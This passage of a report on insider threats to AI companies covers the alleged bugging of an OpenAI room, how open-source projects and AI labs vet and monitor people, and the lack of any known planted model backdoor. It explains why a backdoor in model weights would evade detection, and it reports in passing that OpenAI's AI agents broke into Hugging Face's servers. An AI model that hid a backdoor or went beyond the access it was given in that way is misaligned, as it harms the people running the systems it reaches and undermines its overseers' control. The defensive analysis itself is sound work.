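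Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) describes the complaint against the engineer, Alfozan. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder, whose contents were encrypted, on about 28 September. Before then, Alfozan had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. Security footage showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it.

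The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. OpenAI then added one, and the FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he also allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder elsewhere in the building. OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and its origin. It fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

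Alfozan's purpose is still unclear. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that in October a judge ordered him held without bail as a flight risk, after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On 24 November the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion that says prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over. They then asked to have his release revoked, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

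If the allegations are true, Alfozan's job got him into the building and he needed no special permissions on OpenAI's computers, so restricting access to code and weights would not have stopped him. Recording executives' conversations can't alter a model, but the recordings might help someone who wanted to alter one later.

Some former employees were not surprised by the discovery, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. The staff argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Two people said that OpenAI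 has begun to change its approach.

These sources are anonymous and may be speaking with hindsight, but the warnings long predate the recorder. OpenAI also deserves some credit for finding the device about two days after someone installed it.

| Case | Access used | Harm | How it came to light | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Code for a team's training tasks (alleged) | Disrupted research, extent disputed | Company has not explained | Lawsuit filed, no known ruling |
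| xAI, February and May 2025 | Grok's system prompt | Biased or irrelevant answers | Users noticed | No known charges |
| Google, 2022–23 | Internal files on AI hardware and software | Stolen trade secrets | Google learned of a talk to investors | Convicted of theft, appealing |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Entry to the building (alleged) | Possible recording of executives | Staff found the device | Charged, no verdict |

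### No public case of a planted backdoor

There appears to be no public case of someone joining a leading AI company, earning trust over months or years, and then planting a backdoor in its model. AI agents have done harm with access that developers gave them, but that is a different problem.

This is not very reassuring, because a backdoor in a model's weights could be harder to notice than the change to Grok in May, which was obvious to users. The XZ backdoor was noticed because it slowed things down, but a model with altered weights does the same number of calculations for each token as a clean one, so it would not run slower. Its answers can also look normal until someone uses the trigger.

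The less likely a case is to be discovered and reported, the less we can conclude from the lack of known cases. Suppose that attackers had planted five backdoors, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming public. There would be a 59% chance that we had heard of none of them. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, that figure would fall to about 3%. Nobody knows the real chance, but backdoors are hard to find, which suggests that it is low.

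Companies also have little reason to publicise their failures. ByteDance confirmed its case two months after the dismissal, and only once rumours had spread. AI companies now hire investigators to look for insider threats, but the public may never learn what they find.

The absence of known cases is some evidence that clumsy attempts to plant backdoors are uncommon, since otherwise at least one would probably have surfaced by now, as clumsy thefts have. Interviews and identity checks also make a company harder to infiltrate than an open-source project, and someone who only wants a company's technology can steal it without altering a model.

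But patient attacks can take years, as the one on XZ did, and the rush to hire AI researchers is recent. In January 2024, a search for patient insiders in open-source software would have found event-stream but missed XZ, even though Jia Tan was already publishing XZ's releases.

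## Giving outside contributors the right to change code

XZ's maintainer decided largely alone whether to trust Jia Tan. Larger open-source projects follow written rules for this decision, and Debian, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux kernel check quite different things.

### Debian examines its applicants

A Debian Developer with uploading rights can upload any package to the Debian archive, so a single approval gives a newcomer a lot of power. Debian therefore expects applicants to have maintained packages for at least six months. Many start with a sponsor, a member who checks each package and uploads it for them.

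The applicant also needs an advocate, a developer who has worked with them and will send a signed email about their work and plans. According to Debian's *Applicant's Checklist*, an application manager then asks the applicant about free software and Debian's procedures, and examines samples of their work. Debian's account managers make the final decision, sometimes after a phone call.

Debian members identify themselves with an OpenPGP key, which has a secret half for signing messages and a public half that lets anyone check the signatures. A key can show that the same person sent two messages, but not who that person is. Two existing members must therefore sign the applicant's key to confirm whose it is. Debian's *Step 2* tells applicants to meet a member in person and show a passport, driving licence or other ID, though people who can't do this may get an alternative. Debian's *Key consistency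 checks* lets several members endorse a key instead of signing it, and allows pseudonyms "in certain circumstances".

Debian's *Applying to Become a Member* describes registration as a way to verify people's "identity and intentions" as well as their skills. It's hard to see how registration verifies intentions, since anyone can learn the right answers about free software.

### Apache projects vote

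At the Apache Software Foundation, each project's management committee decides who gets commit rights. The foundation's *Adding committers* describes the usual process. A committee member nominates a contributor, the committee discusses them on a private mailing list, and a week-long vote needs at least three votes in favour and no veto. Members consider how the person takes criticism, whether they help with dull tasks and whether their patches need "only a cursory review". A malicious insider who patiently earned that level of trust could add harmful code more easily.

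The Apache Software Foundation does not ask candidates for proof of identity. They must sign a contributor agreement, whose purpose, according to the foundation's *ASF Contributor Agreements*, is to set the terms for contributing code. A draft of the foundation's privacy policy asks for a legal name on the form but lets people publish a different one. Contributors send the form by email, so an invented name would probably be accepted. The foundation's *Becoming a committer* warns that gaming the criteria will reflect badly on a candidate, but that depends on someone noticing the gaming.

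Apache advises projects to err on the side of inviting people early, because version control makes errors reversible and many projects have died from setting the bar too high. This is sensible for honest mistakes, but removing a bad commit would not have returned any Bitcoin stolen through event-stream, and it would not repair a model already trained on the bad code.

The rules for releases are much stricter. The Apache Software Foundation's *Release Policy* requires at least three committee members to vote for a release. Each must first download the source package, check its signatures, compile it and test it on their own hardware.

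### Linux relies on a chain of maintainers

Only Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, can merge changes into the official kernel, but he can't read them all. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* gives an old example, version 2.6.38, in which he personally chose only 112 of more than 9,500 patches. Most of the rest came from subsystem maintainers, who look after areas such as networking and may collect patches from other maintainers. Each person in this "chain of trust" relies on those below them, and the chain rarely has more than two or three links.

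Contributors add a sign-off line to each patch to certify that they have the right to submit it, and maintainers who pass it on add their own. The sign-offs are a useful record of who handled a change, but they don't guarantee that the change is safe. The Linux kernel used to require a real name for sign-offs. It now asks for "a known identity" and still refuses anonymous contributions. In *docs*, Askar (2025) later removed a leftover ban on pseudonyms from another kernel document.

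Linus Torvalds accepts pull requests only from cryptographically signed tags, according to the Linux kernel's instructions for maintainers. The project's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* traces this reliance on personal keys to 2011, when attackers compromised the project's main servers. Since then, the administrators have assumed that any server could be compromised and have trusted developers instead.

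To get an account on those servers, a developer needs key signatures from at least two existing account holders. *Getting a kernel.org account* explains that the aim is "to build a web of trusted contributors" rather than to check government documents. People can sign keys over a video call if they have met or worked with the developer before. The instructions suggest chatting about past patches and watching out for deepfakes.

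| Project | Identity | Competence | Conduct | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | Members sign or endorse a key | Six months of packaging, questions and work samples | An advocate's account | A pledge to uphold Debian's principles |
| Apache | A signed agreement | Record of contributions | Behaviour on mailing lists, then a vote | Guessed from the record |
| Linux | A known identity, plus two key signatures for an account | Review by subsystem maintainers | Experience of working together | Guessed from the record |

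### How Jia Tan would have fared

Debian would probably have slowed Jia Tan down the most. Jia Tan had plenty of good work to show, and a maintainer as grateful as Collin would have been an enthusiastic advocate. But meeting two members would have been difficult, since there is no public record of Jia Tan meeting another developer in person. A lone attacker might have given up at that point or tried to collect endorsements instead, while a state could have sent someone with a passport to the meetings.

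Debian shipped the backdoor in its pre-release versions despite its membership rules. Those rules cover the people who upload packages but not those who write the software, so a vetted member could package an unvetted author's work. An AI developer that screens its own staff carefully but installs outside libraries has the same problem.

An Apache committee would probably have given Jia Tan commit rights after a year of useful patches. But XZ did not have the three people needed to vote under Apache's rules, so it would have had to recruit more maintainers. The extra maintainers might have helped more than the vote itself, since Collin would no longer have been coping alone.

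Voters in Apache's release process might still have missed the XZ backdoor. The backdoor went only into Debian and Red Hat style packages, so voters who compiled XZ in the ordinary way would have got a clean program. They would have had a better chance of catching it if they had rebuilt the release archive from the repository and compared their copy with the one up for release.

Jia Tan could not have merged code directly into the official Linux kernel, but might still have joined its chain of trust. The kernel has its own XZ code, and according to Cox's timeline, Collin sent the kernel developers a patch on 20 March 2024 that listed Jia Tan as a maintainer of that code alongside himself. The attack became public nine days later. Collin was vouching for someone he had worked with for two years, as maintainers are supposed to do under the kernel's system.

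### When good work becomes cheap

All three projects treat useful work as a sign of good faith. That made more sense when contributing took effort. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* points out that contributors once had to learn a project's customs and format a patch correctly, whereas AI can now produce a pull request in seconds. Reviewing one is no easier than before. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, stopped paying for security reports after AI-written ones overwhelmed them.

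GitHub now lets projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from existing collaborators. Maintainers can also temporarily restrict certain users. GitHub is considering further rules, such as requiring contributors to link each pull request to an issue that describes the problem.

Vouch, a tool that the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026, blocks contributions from people nobody has vouched for. Each project decides for itself whom to vouch for (Willison, 2026, *Vouch*). On GitHub, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, someone with write access vouches for a newcomer in a comment, and the tool can automatically close pull requests from everyone else. Maintainers can also block people by "denouncing" them, and projects can share their lists. In Hashimoto's own projects, newcomers only have to introduce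 themselves and describe what they would like to do.

Jia Tan would have needed only a few minutes to do that. Vouch is meant to stop low-effort contributions, and being vouched for doesn't give anyone the right to merge code, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. But if projects share lists, a patient insider could earn trust in a small, lenient project and have it carry over to a more important one. An unfair denunciation could spread in the same way.

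GitHub also wants to give people more visible credit for sorting bug reports and improving documentation, as evidence that they understand a project. This would help many underappreciated volunteers, but it would also have helped Jia Tan, who backdoored XZ after contributing documentation and translations as well as code.

GitHub acknowledges that these restrictions can hurt first-time contributors acting in good faith the most. A student who spots a bug in a data-processing script may not know anyone on the project, and may give up if their pull request is closed automatically. Some of these people would have become maintainers. XZ and event-stream were easy targets partly because nobody else was helping, so a project that turns away too many newcomers may become less secure.

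### Searching for suspicious contributors

*Beneath the Mask* tested whether a program could pick out someone like Jia Tan from public contribution records. The data, mostly from GitHub, covered XZ and 19 other projects that systemd depends on directly or indirectly. Each project had between 14 and 307 contributors.

One search found that 40 of the 1,996 people who had written a pull request had merged their own pull requests without review by anyone else. The search then kept only those who had done so within two years of their first contribution, and removed long-standing contributors and some odd cases in the data. This left Jia Tan and three others who appeared innocent.

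The other search was for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while active for less than 20% of its history. Jia Tan had written 17.4% of XZ's commits in 12.5% of its history. After similar filtering, this search also returned Jia Tan and three apparently innocent people, one of whom the first search had also found.

Three false alarms among almost 2,000 people is a low rate, about 0.15%, but at that rate a search of a million honest contributors would still flag about 1,500 of them. The miss rate is unknown, because the data contained only one known attacker and the study's thresholds were chosen with knowledge of that attacker's record. An attacker who knew the rules could wait 25 months before merging their own work, or use a second false identity to approve it.

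The self-merging search could have flagged Jia Tan in December 2022, over a year before the backdoor. The study cleared most of the innocent people it flagged by checking company email addresses or project websites, and one had taken over a project after meeting its previous maintainer. An honest volunteer with a pseudonym and no employer to point to would have looked much like Jia Tan, so searches like this are a reasonable way to decide whose work to review again, but not whom to remove.

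### Real names and pseudonyms

Debian's contributors have long disagreed about whether to verify identity with passports or other government ID. One argued on the Debian mailing lists (2009) that Debian did little review of its maintainers' code and that a malicious package could cause billions of dollars in damage, so Debian needed "a physical person that we can prosecute and send to jail". In *What defines an identity?*, gwolf (2014) refuses to rely on government ID when signing keys and prefers to know the person, even if only by a pseudonym.

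The threat of jail probably deters some people. The event-stream attacker might have hesitated if Tarr had asked to see a passport. But jail is much less of a threat to someone whose own government is paying for the attack. That government can also issue a genuine passport in an invented name, and a volunteer checking it at a conference couldn't tell. Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) write in the summary of *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, a talk for an October 2026 Linux conference, that a "North Korean developer" problem already plagues companies and open-source projects.

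A ban on pseudonyms would exclude honest people. Hyperledger's *What is the policy on accepting DCOs from contributors operating under pseudonyms?* mentions contributors who use pseudonyms because they have faced online harassment or expect to. It also notes that some pseudonyms look like real names, so a ban that relied on how names look would have let Jia Tan in.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies. Participants said that some organisations that use open-source software now check the identity of every maintainer, and that banning software was an option if authorities found inappropriate foreign influence. Others preferred to judge a project by its reputation and its visible development process. Screening by country seems a poor compromise, because it would exclude many honest developers and a state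 could evade it by inventing a developer from another country.

Reading the code has limits too. One participant at the meeting said nobody really reviews open-source code. The group also discussed how an attacker could copy a textbook example of a common security weakness into the code and then claim it was a mistake.

The Linux Foundation is working on a replacement for the kernel's key-signing system, partly because of the XZ attack. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* lists two problems with the present system: people can see who has signed whose key, and signing by hand is too laborious for most projects. The new system would use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove they are a real, unique person without revealing anything else. Its developers planned to have a version ready for kernel maintainers to review in October 2026.

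If XZ's mailing list had required proof that each account belonged to a different real person, one person could not easily have posted as Jia Tan, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, but a team of three could have done so without cheating. A stable pseudonym is probably enough for someone who only submits patches. A project can reasonably ask that anyone who publishes releases has met two other maintainers.

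### Who can change AI libraries

An AI developer that installs an outside library relies on that library's choice of maintainers. In 2025, under PyTorch's governance rules, each part of the library had its own maintainers. A small group of core maintainers oversaw them, and a lead core maintainer had the final say. People held these positions as individuals and could keep them if they changed employers. A bot merged pull requests after checking the approvals against a public list of who could approve changes to which files.

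Transformers, a library for running and training published models, was more centralised than PyTorch, whose users depended on people at several organisations. Many outsiders contributed to Transformers, but staff at Hugging Face, the company behind it, merged the changes and published the releases, so its users depended on Hugging Face's hiring and internal controls.

### Granting rights in stages

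Small projects often hand over every right at once, as Tarr did with event-stream. Jia Tan received these rights gradually but could then use most of them alone. A safer procedure would grant four rights separately and require a second person for each.

| Right | Before granting it | Second person | Expires if unused for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review: approve other people's changes | Several useful contributions | A longer-standing maintainer must also approve | 12 months |
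| Merge: accept approved changes | Six months of work and three maintainers' votes | Someone other than the change's author must approve it | 6 months |
| Release: publish a new version | A year of work, and two maintainers have met the person | Another maintainer rebuilds the release from the repository and compares it | 6 months |
| Administration: change permissions, test settings, security contacts or the website | A vote by the existing administrators | Another administrator approves each change | 3 months |

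Debian's six-month requirement and Apache's three votes are precedents for parts of this table, but the other numbers are guesses that a project should adjust. The table counts some apparently minor chores, such as running the website, as administration because Jia Tan exploited them.

Suppose a volunteer called Ana fixes data-loading bugs in an open-model project for eight months and earns the right to merge code. She then starts a new job and stops contributing. After six months of inactivity, her merge right expires, so an attacker who steals her password the following year can't use it to merge anything. If Ana returns, two maintainers can confirm her identity and restore the right the same day. Expiry shouldn't feel like a punishment, or people will make pointless changes to keep their access.

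XZ could not have followed this procedure, because it had only one active maintainer when Jia Tan arrived. A project in that position could ask a Linux distribution or a foundation to provide the second person for releases. That person would spend a few hours on each version, far less than a co-maintainer would.

Jia Tan would probably still have earned the rights to review and merge. Publishing the altered archive would have been much riskier, because a second person's copy would not have matched it. The hidden test files could still have reached the repository, especially if the same attacker controlled the account that approved them. At least one person approving a change should therefore be someone other maintainers have met.

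## Screening and monitoring employees

An AI company can find out much more about a new engineer than XZ's maintainer could about Jia Tan. It can check a passport, call former employers and watch what the engineer does on its computers. But these checks cost money, reduce goodwill and raise many false alarms, so the company has to decide whom to check.

### Matching checks to the damage a role could do

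According to *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a federal guide to personnel vetting, US agencies decide how closely to check someone partly by judging how much damage a person in their position could do. The government's definition of vetting, which RAND quotes, covers people "throughout their federal service", so the checks continue after hiring.

In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel applied this idea to AI companies in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. They suggest that most employees need only a check of their legal status and a search of official lists of restricted people. Staff who use unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, would also face a review of their foreign contacts. Reviewers would look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with people from those countries, and business or financial ties.

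The few employees who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. Reviewers would weigh factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, as US agencies do for security clearances.

Khawam and Schnabel focus mainly on export controls, so their tiers depend largely on what an employee could reveal. A company worried about tampering should also ask what each employee could change. For example, the engineer who decides which checkpoint to restart a training run from belongs in the top tier, even if they never run a weapons test.

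The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, has drafted a stricter scheme. Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level in RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, aims to withstand the most capable state attackers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) imagine an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who could work for years and spend up to $1 billion. The draft standard covers tampering as well as theft.

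It assigns every position a sensitivity level from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the model weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but the company checks it using only sources a private employer can lawfully consult.

| Level | Background checks | Monitoring | Obligations and access limits |
|---|---|---|---|
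| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Deeper than SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than SenL-2 | Closer than SenL-2 | Must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Closer than SenL-3 | Must also give notice of travel, and needs an escort in secure areas |
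| SenL-5 | Interviews as for SenL-4, with checks repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving; can enter secure areas unescorted, but never alone |

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against such attackers and suggest companies may need government help. A state with that budget could send someone with a real degree and an honest career, or recruit an employee who has already passed every check. The draft therefore also requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. This rule probably matters more than the interviews, because it still protects the weights when interviewers misjudge someone.

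Few organisations could adopt the whole scheme today. The SL5 Task Force acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at leading AI developers falls short of SL5. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how to protect research ideas, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe a more gradual path with five levels. The third level includes an insider-threat programme, which they think an ordinary company could start now. Only the top two levels include government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and they expect security at those levels to change how the organisation works.

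### Why most people a test flags are innocent

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are hostile insiders. It gives everyone a test that flags 80% of hostile insiders and 5% of honest employees. The test flags four of the five insiders, but also about 250 of the 4,995 honest employees. Only four of the roughly 254 people flagged, or 1.6%, are hostile.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

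P(hostile, given a flag) = (0.80 × 0.001) ÷ (0.80 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.016

Most of the people flagged are honest because honest employees outnumber hostile ones by 999 to one. If the test caught all five insiders, the share of flagged people who were hostile would rise only to about 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to about 7%.

The company could give the 254 people a second test that was just as accurate. This would leave about three hostile insiders and a dozen honest employees, few enough to investigate. But it works this well only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. An honest engineer with family in China might fail both for the same reason.

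The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reached a similar conclusion about lie detectors. It considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 security agency employees, including 10 spies, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than real ones are likely to be. According to CBS News, a test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,606 innocent people, or about 200 for each spy caught.

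Polygraphs are more informative when investigators already have suspects. The National Research Council gives the example of a test that catches half of those who lie. If half the people taking it are guilty, someone who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty. If only one in 1,000 is guilty, the chance is 0.4%. An AI company would therefore learn much more by testing the six people who could have altered a checkpoint than by testing its whole staff every year.

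Federal law has stopped most private US employers from using polygraphs since 1988. But the same arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, which could include background checks or software that scores employees' behaviour.

Screening may still deter some attackers, even if it catches few of them. The National Research Council accepts this, but warns that false alarms can make an organisation lose good staff and that passing results can create a false sense of security. Screening is also a poor sole defence. In the example above, if the test catches or misses each insider independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five gets through, and one may be enough to plant a backdoor. Nor can any test at hiring identify someone who turns hostile three years later.

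Graded vetting makes the false alarms easier to handle. If only 50 of the 5,000 employees can alter the weights, the test will wrongly flag two or three of them, and the company can investigate each case properly. Attackers will also target those 50 jobs, so a flag there is more likely to be correct.

The figure of five insiders is invented, and the real number could be much lower. In 2003 the National Research Council mentioned one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would most likely have no hostile insiders, so everyone it flagged would be innocent.

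### Checks after hiring

Background checks go out of date. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the UK government can go ten years without formally reviewing a standard security clearance, and seven years for the highest level. Repeating the checks every 13 to 18 months, as the SL5 draft proposes, is a clear improvement, but it still leaves more than a year in which someone could fall into debt or meet a recruiter. RUSI would prefer continuous evaluation but admits this is still largely an aspiration.

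Access reviews are simpler because nobody has to judge anyone's character. Every three months, say, a manager could check what each team member can change and remove any access they no longer need. An engineer who moved from pretraining to product demonstrations in the spring might still be able to overwrite checkpoints in the autumn, and the manager would remove that access during the review.

To detect tampering, a company also needs to log who changed the data filters, who wrote to checkpoint storage and which file each training run restarted from. Khawam and Schnabel recommend logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce sensitive information that isn't stored in any file.

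The people whose actions appear in a log shouldn't be able to edit it. Even a log they can't edit can mislead, as when a former intern scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google. But after an incident, logs can narrow thousands of possible culprits to a handful.

Monitoring software misses much of what happens away from a screen. RUSI argues that colleagues and managers are often the best, and sometimes the only, detectors of insider risk, provided they have a channel they trust for reporting concerns.

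The signs they should look for are less clear. The SL5 draft reproduces US government guidance that cites "compelling evidence" that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. RUSI is more sceptical and says some published lists of warning signs appear to rest on little more than guesswork. Both could be right, since many saboteurs may have been angry beforehand even though most angry employees never sabotage anything.

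A grievance is a better reason for a manager to step in than for the security team to investigate the employee. If a dispute over computing resources led to the alleged sabotage at ByteDance, a fair way to share processors and appeal decisions might have helped more than closer surveillance.

When someone leaves, the company should remove all their access to its systems. Disabling the main login is easy, but a storage password saved in a training script may still work, and an AI agent may still be running with the former employee's permissions. The employee may also have commit rights to a public repository through a personal account. If the company is dismissing someone, it should remove their access before or during the meeting where it tells them. Someone who resigns on good terms can reasonably keep some access until their last day, but doesn't need to be able to change model weights.

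### Executives who can override the rules

Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about senior leaders, who can often override security controls. This is hard to address because the people who run the controls usually work for those leaders. Some companies do restrict where executives can go. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation.

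An executive who wanted to tamper with a model would more likely order someone else to do it than go to the building in person. Under the SL5 draft, a chief executive could not change the weights alone, but could still put pressure on the two people who can. Those people need to be able to refuse, and to report the order to a body the executive can't dismiss, such as a committee of independent directors. The committee could also receive an automatic notice whenever anyone overrides a security control. Executives who can approve exceptions should go through the same vetting as the custodians.

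One weakness of the SL5 draft is that it lets a company's own chief security officer certify that its secure facilities meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A security officer who reports to the chief executive may find it hard to fail a facility that the company has spent heavily on.

### The dispute over foreign-born researchers

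US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export to that person's home country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use them. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

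A ban would affect a large part of the field. Khawam and Schnabel cite figures showing that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also report that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72% now work at US institutions.

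For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The article also reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants.

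The engineers in the Google and OpenAI cases were both foreign nationals, but two cases are weak evidence for tighter limits in a workforce with so many foreign researchers. Suppose 1,500 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example were foreign nationals, including all five hostile insiders. Excluding the whole group would remove 1,495 innocent people, and a state could get around the rule, just as it could get around a similar rule for open-source developers.

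Khawam and Schnabel would rather judge people by their contacts and conduct than by their nationality. This is fairer, but immigrants would still bear most of the burden. An engineer who phones her parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, while a colleague from Ohio with large gambling debts may have no foreign contacts. A company that asks employees about foreign contacts should also ask about debts.

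Some restrictions would remain even for people who pass screening. Licence exceptions cover nationals of partner countries but not Chinese nationals, so the company must apply for each person separately and keep them off the controlled work while they wait. US arms rules are stricter, with a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel would keep these employees away from certain weapons-related tests rather than from the models in general.

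### California law and federal help

Most leading US AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. In his view, a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

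A spy who read such a report might learn what investigators knew and how they found it. But the right to a copy protects the many innocent people whom any screening will flag. For example, an engineer could discover that the investigator had confused her with someone of the same name.

Thiergart and colleagues also list California's privacy rules and Illinois's law on biometric data as open questions for monitoring staff.

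Federal agencies may be able to help with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials until 3 October to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help the partnerships may include, but doesn't specify what that would involve.

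Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and send the company only a recommendation on access. Alternatively, Congress could override the relevant parts of state law for a few defined roles. The first option would let companies benefit from intelligence that no private investigator has. But if an agency recommends against access without giving reasons, neither the company nor the employee can spot a mistake. An independent reviewer with access to the file should at least hear appeals.

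### When monitoring discourages dissent

A monitoring system may not distinguish someone who sabotages a model from someone who warns outsiders about it, because both might search for documents outside their usual work, copy files and contact people at other organisations. Official definitions don't always make the distinction either. One US government definition, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, lists "unauthorized disclosure of national security information" alongside espionage and terrorism. A company that adopted the same wording for its own secrets would put whistleblowers in the same category as spies.

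OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. On 1 October 2026, Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

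Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

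OpenAI disputes this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give further details.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company needs rules about what its staff share with outside evaluators, since even a well-meant disclosure could reveal a security weakness. But the researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged others from speaking freely about safety. That seems likely, whatever the three did, because colleagues who don't know exactly which rule was broken will probably say less to be safe.

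Making employees afraid to report concerns is a security problem as well as an ethical one. If colleagues are often the best at spotting insider threats, they need to feel safe reporting them, particularly when the suspect is their boss. A company could publish clear rules for talking to outside evaluators and name someone who can approve a disclosure quickly. It should also keep the team that investigates leaks away from the channel that receives safety complaints.

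### What AI companies say they do

AI companies have been hiring people with experience of catching spies. Constantin reported in November 2026 that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, joined in August 2025 after nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board.

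OpenAI has also divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In a filing before its stock market listing, it said it had been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that states or competitors might put pressure on staff after they joined. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every risk in such filings, but an admission that people have already applied under false identities is more informative than a general warning.

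Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the SL5 draft, although Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

Most of these measures target espionage. Former intelligence officers know how states recruit people, which also helps against tampering, but they may not recognise a suspicious change to a data filter, so they will need to work closely with engineers who can.

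## Deciding what AI agents may contribute

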